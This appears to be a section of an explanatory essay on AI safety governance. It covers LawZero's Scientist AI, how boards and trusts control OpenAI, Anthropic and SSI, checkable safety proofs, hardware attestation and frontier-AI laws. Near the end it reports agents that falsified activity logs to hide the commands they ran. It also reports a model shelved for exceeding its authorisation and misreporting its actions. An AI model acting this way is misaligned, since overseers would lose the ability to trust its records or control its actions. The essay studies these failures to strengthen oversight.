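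Bengio gives several reasons to think the cost will be low. Scientist AI can use the same kinds of network as ordinary models and most of the same raw text, so it can adopt the labs' improvements as they appear. Its training resembles pretraining, the stage in which ordinary models learn to predict text, and he says pretraining works better than reinforcement learning. He also expects it to be more capable, because a model that learns causes should cope better when circumstances change. For example, ice-cream sales and drownings rise together in summer. A model that had learned only this pattern might predict that banning ice cream would reduce drownings, while one that had learned that hot weather causes both would not.

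Using Scientist AI as a guardrail, however, would take extra computing power. Wiblin estimated that a company which trained a monitor as capable as its agent would need about twice as much, and Bengio said that was roughly right, although a company that uses a second full-scale language model as a monitor already needs a similar amount. Scientist AI would save computing power only if one network served as both agent and monitor, as in the agent that LawZero has not yet built.

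At least one safety method has spread because it improved the product. In 2022 OpenAI reported, in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, that people preferred the answers of a model with 1.3 billion weights trained on human ratings to those of an ordinary model more than a hundred times larger. Every major lab now uses some version of this training. But it is a form of reinforcement learning, which Bengio once called "evil" on a slide and which LawZero's Scientist AI has to do without. The image networks that researchers trained to be easier to verify are a less encouraging precedent, because they became less accurate.

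The evidence for Scientist AI itself so far consists of these arguments and a theorem about honesty. The comparison of small models would be the first real test, and it is the cheapest part of LawZero's plan.

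## Who can hold a private programme to its purpose?

It is too early to know whether LawZero and Safe Superintelligence (SSI) will keep their promises. OpenAI and Anthropic also began as private organisations with a safety mission, and both have since had to raise very large sums. Their histories are therefore the best available evidence about which legal controls work.

### OpenAI's four-day dismissal

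OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit with no shareholders. Its board could stop any project, and the state was the main outsider with any legal power over the board. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

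By 2019 OpenAI needed more money for computing than donors would give, so it set up a company under the nonprofit that could take investment. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Investors had no vote on the board, so the nonprofit's directors could still overrule the company or dismiss its chief executive.

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with them. *As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) recounts that employees revolted, investors applied heavy pressure, and Altman was back four days later. Most of the directors who had removed him then left the board. The investors had no legal power to reverse the decision, but they did not need it because nearly all the staff had threatened to move to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor,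 which would have left the board in charge of a company with almost no staff. Many employees had also been about to sell shares in a deal that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion. An independent review later found that the dismissal resulted from a breakdown in trust, not a dispute about safety, so nobody knows whether the staff would have backed the board if it had dismissed Altman over a dangerous model.

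State officials have had more success. OpenAI's original 2024 restructuring plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware and California pressed OpenAI to reconsider, and it dropped that part in 2025. Under the final deal in October 2025, the commercial arm became a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must weigh a public purpose alongside profit. The deal removed the caps on returns, and the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and a 26% stake. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, told Fortune (2025) that his office would "not be in court opposing" the plan and had secured concessions, which the threat of a lawsuit presumably helped it win.

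The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI sets out who can now block what:

- The foundation alone appoints and removes the company's directors. The company needs its written consent to change its mission, sell itself or give anyone else a vote on directors.
- On safety and security, the company's directors may consider only the mission, and must ignore the shareholders' financial interests.
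- The foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.
- The foundation must give the state 21 days' notice before it agrees to a change of control or mission. The state has no veto, but it would have time to go to court.

In practice, after an internal group assesses a model's risks, Altman, as chief executive, or somebody he designates still makes the first decision on whether it is safe enough to release. The committee has to overrule that decision to stop the release. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, does not sit on the company's board, and neither does Paul Christiano, who joined the foundation's board in September 2026 and once worked with MIRI on probabilities for mathematical sentences. But many of the foundation's directors serve on both boards. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of nonprofit law, told Stokel-Walker that for directors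 in that position "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The critic Robert Weissman told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business. The events of 2023 support him, since the one time the board used its full power, its decision lasted four days. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) argues that the outcome still contradicts the charitable mission, but calls it a substantial improvement on the first proposal. It gives most weight to the rule about ignoring shareholders. That rule would have made little difference in 2023, when the pressure on the board came mainly from people threatening to leave.

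### Anthropic's trust

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation with no nonprofit parent. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) says the company must balance its shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit.

This duty is hard to enforce. Under Delaware law, directors meet it if they are informed, have no personal interest in the decision, and make a choice that a person of sound judgment could approve. Only shareholders can sue over a breach. In a private company they must together own 2% of the shares, but in a listed one $2 million worth is enough. Anthropic's share offering in November 2026 therefore made a lawsuit much easier, since about 24,100 shares would be enough at the offer price of $83. People who own no shares still cannot sue over a breach of this duty,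 however badly the company's AI harms them, and no attorney general represents them as Delaware's represents the beneficiaries of OpenAI's nonprofit.

Experts quoted in ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) said that Anthropic has wide leeway in how it measures its benefit to society. Its legal form, the public benefit corporation, mainly protects directors who want to be careful. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor, gave the example of Twitter, whose directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer whatever they thought of him as an owner. The directors of a public benefit corporation could have refused it. But directors who don't want to be careful are under little pressure to change their minds.

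Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees who hold no shares in the company, is responsible for holding it to its purpose. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) reports that the Trust was originally designed to elect one of five directors, rising over time to three. Since February 2026 it has had the right to elect four of seven. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that trustees serve renewable one-year terms and appoint their own successors. One of them is Ben Bernanke, who ran the US central bank during the 2008 financial crisis. The trustees' power lies almost entirely in choosing directors. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) notes that Anthropic's filing explicitly denies them any authority over daily management or strategy.

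The Trust's majority is also weaker than it looks. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in October that one of the Trust's four board seats had been empty since May. That left three directors chosen by the Trust and three chosen by shareholders, and the chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. The Trust's directors therefore went at least five months without the votes to overrule the others.

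The Trust has less control over one of the four seats, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of a TechCrunch report. If the board's nominating committee objects to the Trust's choice for that seat, or to the Trust removing that director without cause, the committee can put the matter to an employee vote. The Trust can therefore be sure of filling only three of the seven seats. Amodei's sister Daniela, the company's president, sits on the committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* Many employees joined Anthropic because of its mission and might well back the trustees, but they also own shares, as did the staff who demanded Altman's return.

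The share offering mainly changed who chooses the other three directors. Before it, holders of ordinary shares elected two and investors with preferred shares elected one. Now the seven founders jointly hold a single special share, which carries 50.1% of the general vote and lets them choose all three. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, quotes the filing's warning that public shareholders "generally will not be able to affect the outcome" of any vote. The special share lapses if fewer than three founders remain for 90 days. Directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would slow any takeover of the board.

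Amazon and Google own 14.6% and 13.4% of Anthropic, but their shares carry no general vote, which strongly protects the company against a takeover. This gives less protection against financial pressure. Anthropic had promised to pay about $70.7 billion in the year from September 2026, mostly for computing, and those payments would still be due if the board held back a new model for six months. People without a vote can also defeat a board, as they did at OpenAI in 2023.

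It is also unclear who would decide to hold a model back. Kevin Frazier, a law professor at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he had not seen a rule in Anthropic's prospectus explicitly sending such decisions to the board. He called the reliance on five trustees "a gamble of sorts on the character of those individuals".

### Releases held back, promises dropped

OpenAI and Anthropic have each delayed a release over safety concerns. In 2019 OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months because it feared misuse. Anthropic had a working version of Claude in the summer of 2022, before ChatGPT appeared, but waited until March 2023 to release it because it did not want to speed up the AI race.

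The clearest recent case is GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT in October 2026. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that OpenAI confirmed in late September that it would not release the model. Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, reports that Saachi Jain, the head of safety, explained the decision by saying the model had done worse than its predecessor on two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and whether it accurately reported what it had done. Withholding the model was a real setback for a company with impatient customers, and OpenAI could have released it without anyone outside knowing the results. But the setback was limited, since a successor came out about seven weeks later.

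Companies have abandoned or weakened other promises. In July 2023 OpenAI pledged a fifth of the computing power it had then secured to its superalignment team, but disbanded the team within a year. In 2025 it added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Anthropic promised in 2023 to pause training more powerful models if its safety measures fell behind. In February 2026 it replaced this with a narrower commitment, arguing that stopping alone would achieve little while its competitors went ahead.

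The two companies have therefore kept their promises about individual models more reliably than their promises about what they would do if they fell behind. Managers can hold back one model and release a better one a few weeks later. But a company that promises to stop regardless of what its rivals do could fall behind by keeping its word, and both companies have loosened promises of that kind. Such promises offer little protection if they lapse under competition, because competition is the main reason to want them.

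### LawZero's board

LawZero chose to be a nonprofit to escape market and government pressure. A nonprofit has no shares, so nobody can buy control of it. In January 2026, LawZero announced a board chaired by Maria Eitel, who founded the Nike Foundation. The other members named then were Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari, and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, the president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio told Goldman that LawZero would face difficult decisions that were not just technical, and that the board should help keep its mission grounded in democratic values and human rights.

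LawZero's board members are well-known people with reputations to protect and no shares to sell. Most are not AI researchers, however, so on technical questions they will depend heavily on Bengio, whom they are also supposed to oversee. LawZero has described the board's purpose more fully than its powers. It is unclear, for example, whether Bengio could license Scientist AI to a frontier lab against the board's wishes. If the board overruled him, it could face the problem OpenAI's directors had, because much of the staff and many of the donors came because of Bengio.

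OpenAI began as a nonprofit and set up a commercial arm when it needed billions for computing. LawZero, also a nonprofit, will need billions to build a full-scale Scientist AI, and it may be tempted to do the same if governments don't provide the money. The best time to write down what such an arm could never do is before any investor has a stake in those limits.

### Control of SSI

Little is public about who controls SSI beyond the names of its two top executives and some of its investors. The company has not announced who sits on its board, how its shareholders' votes are divided, or whether its charter commits the directors to safety. If it is an ordinary corporation, its directors owe their duties to the company and its shareholders, and the promise on its website to keep safety ahead of capability is not one of those duties.

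The one known test of control was Meta's offer to buy the company. Sutskever was able to refuse it, perhaps with other shareholders' support, although Gross was more willing to sell. It is unknown whether anyone could block Sutskever. He helped fire a chief executive over a lack of candour, so he knows why such a power might be needed and how easily it can fail.

### What a proof would add

All these arrangements depend on a board member noticing that something is wrong, but directors learn most of what they know about a model from the people they supervise. Outsiders know even less. They have only OpenAI's word for how GPT-6.1 Astra did on its tests and for the claim that later models did better.

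Proofs would let a company replace a vague promise, such as SSI's to keep safety "ahead", with one that others can check. If SSI promised never to run a model without a valid proof that the probability of a stated harm was below one in 10,000, a director, a court or a customer could find out whether it had kept its word. A proof could not settle who has the right to accept that risk on everyone's behalf, and it could not force a company to stop, but it would give those who can force it to stop better grounds for doing so.

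An outsider would need four things to check one. The water plant from earlier can serve as the example.

| What the outsider needs | At the water plant | Can the lab share it without giving away the model? |
|---|---|---|
| The claim | The chlorine stays within its limit all year, with probability at least 0.9999 | Yes |
| The assumptions | Demand stays between 200 and 900 litres a second, and the sensors fail independently | Usually, though attackers can read the list too |
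| The proof | Every step from the assumptions to the claim, in a form that a program can check | Yes, if it concerns only a gatekeeper; usually not, if it concerns the network's weights |
| Evidence that the running system is the one the proof covers | A record of exactly which software the plant's computer has loaded | Yes |

A proof about a gatekeeper doesn't include the AI's weights, so the company can publish it in full. A proof about the network itself refers to the weights at nearly every step. To keep the weights secret, inspectors could run the checker on the lab's premises and publish only the result. Another option is a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic method of convincing somebody that a statement is true without showing them why. This would remove the need to trust the inspectors, but it takes far more computing than an ordinary check, so it is poorly suited to proofs about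 very large networks.

Scientist AI's assumptions are the hardest part of it to check. Its theorem applies only if the training never rewarded predictions for their effects. To check this, an outsider would have to see how LawZero chose its data, how it scored the network, and why it kept one saved version instead of another. A nonprofit could open those records to inspectors, but a company with competitors would be much less willing, because the records would show how to train the model.

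### Is it the same machine?

A lab could have a perfectly good proof about one model and run another. Standard security tools can make this harder:

1. The lab calculates a hash of the weights and of the software around them. A hash is a short fingerprint, typically 256 bits long, that changes completely if a single weight changes. Nobody can work out the weights from it.
2. Inspectors who have checked the proof sign the hash with a secret key. Anyone can use the matching public key to confirm that the signature is theirs.
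3. When a server loads the model, a protected part of its hardware calculates the hash again and signs it with a key that the manufacturer built in. This is called hardware attestation.
4. A customer or regulator sends the server a random number, which the hardware has to include in its signed reply so that the lab can't reuse an old one. If the hash in the reply matches the one the inspectors signed, the server has loaded the approved version.

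The hash has to cover the surrounding software as well as the weights, because LawZero's planned agent would keep its goal in that software. A model that learns on the job, as Sutskever wants SSI's to do, would stop matching its signed hash as soon as its weights changed, so inspectors would have to sign each new version.

Attestation shows what one server is running, but not whether the lab is running another copy elsewhere. Ruling that out would require accounting for all the lab's chips. Attestation also depends on the hardware's key staying secret. In October 2025 researchers at Georgia Tech, Purdue University and a security company showed that somebody with physical access to a server could extract such keys from recent Intel and AMD processors, using equipment costing less than $1,000. This is a serious weakness here because the lab under inspection, or a data centre it pays, has physical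 access to the servers. The chip maker may not be neutral. Nvidia, whose AI chips can produce these signed replies, owns part of both SSI and Anthropic.

Even the right software may not behave as the proof assumed, so outsiders also need records of what the system did, but these can be false. Lu and Bengio report that in the incident where OpenAI's agents left one another notes, the agents also worked out how to make an activity record show one command when they had run another. About 7% of the agents that investigators examined had tried this on a small scale. Lu and Bengio suggest copying the system's actions and network traffic through a one-way channel to a monitor that the agent can't reach or write to. They also want labs and countries to collect such evidence in a common form, with confidential details removed, because no single organisation sees enough failures to recognise every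 danger.

### What the law requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026. It applies to any developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and it has stricter rules for developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

- A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. It must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from using its models internally.
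- Any developer above the computing threshold must publish basic information when it releases a new model, and large ones must add a summary of their risk assessments.
- Any developer above the threshold must report critical safety incidents to the state, generally within 15 days. It may not mislead the public about catastrophic risks or punish safety staff who report them.

The European Union's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to fine their developers since August 2026. The strictest duties apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations and include assessing and reducing serious risks. Most of the resulting documents go to the regulator, not the public. New York has passed a law similar to California's, but it does not take effect until January 2027.

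Companies also report on themselves. Delaware requires a public benefit corporation to report to its shareholders on its public purpose at least every two years, and OpenAI's agreement with California requires public reports every year. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), planned as the first of a yearly series, measures progress towards five goals. The first goal is that "the technical problems of AI safety are solved". The Trust adds a commentary at the end, but Anthropic chooses the goals and writes the assessment. None of these laws requires a proof, or evidence that the model in use is the one the company tested.

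These laws also require the least of a lab that has released nothing. Reaching California's computing threshold would take about 69 million chip-hours at the speed assumed earlier for LawZero's models, or roughly $210 million at $3 per chip-hour. SSI can afford that, but it has not disclosed whether it has trained a model that large. If it has, it must report serious incidents and protect its safety staff. SSI has no product, so it almost certainly earns too little to be required to publish a framework or report on internal use. Nvidia's revenue would count towards SSI's total only if Nvidia controlled the company. LawZero's planned small models would each use about 1/800 of the computing needed to reach the threshold.

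The European law applies once a developer puts a model on the European market, and it exempts research and testing before then. SSI could therefore follow its original plan, build a superintelligence in Palo Alto and use it only within the company, and neither law would require it to publish anything about the system's safety. SSI would have to report any serious incident to California within 15 days.
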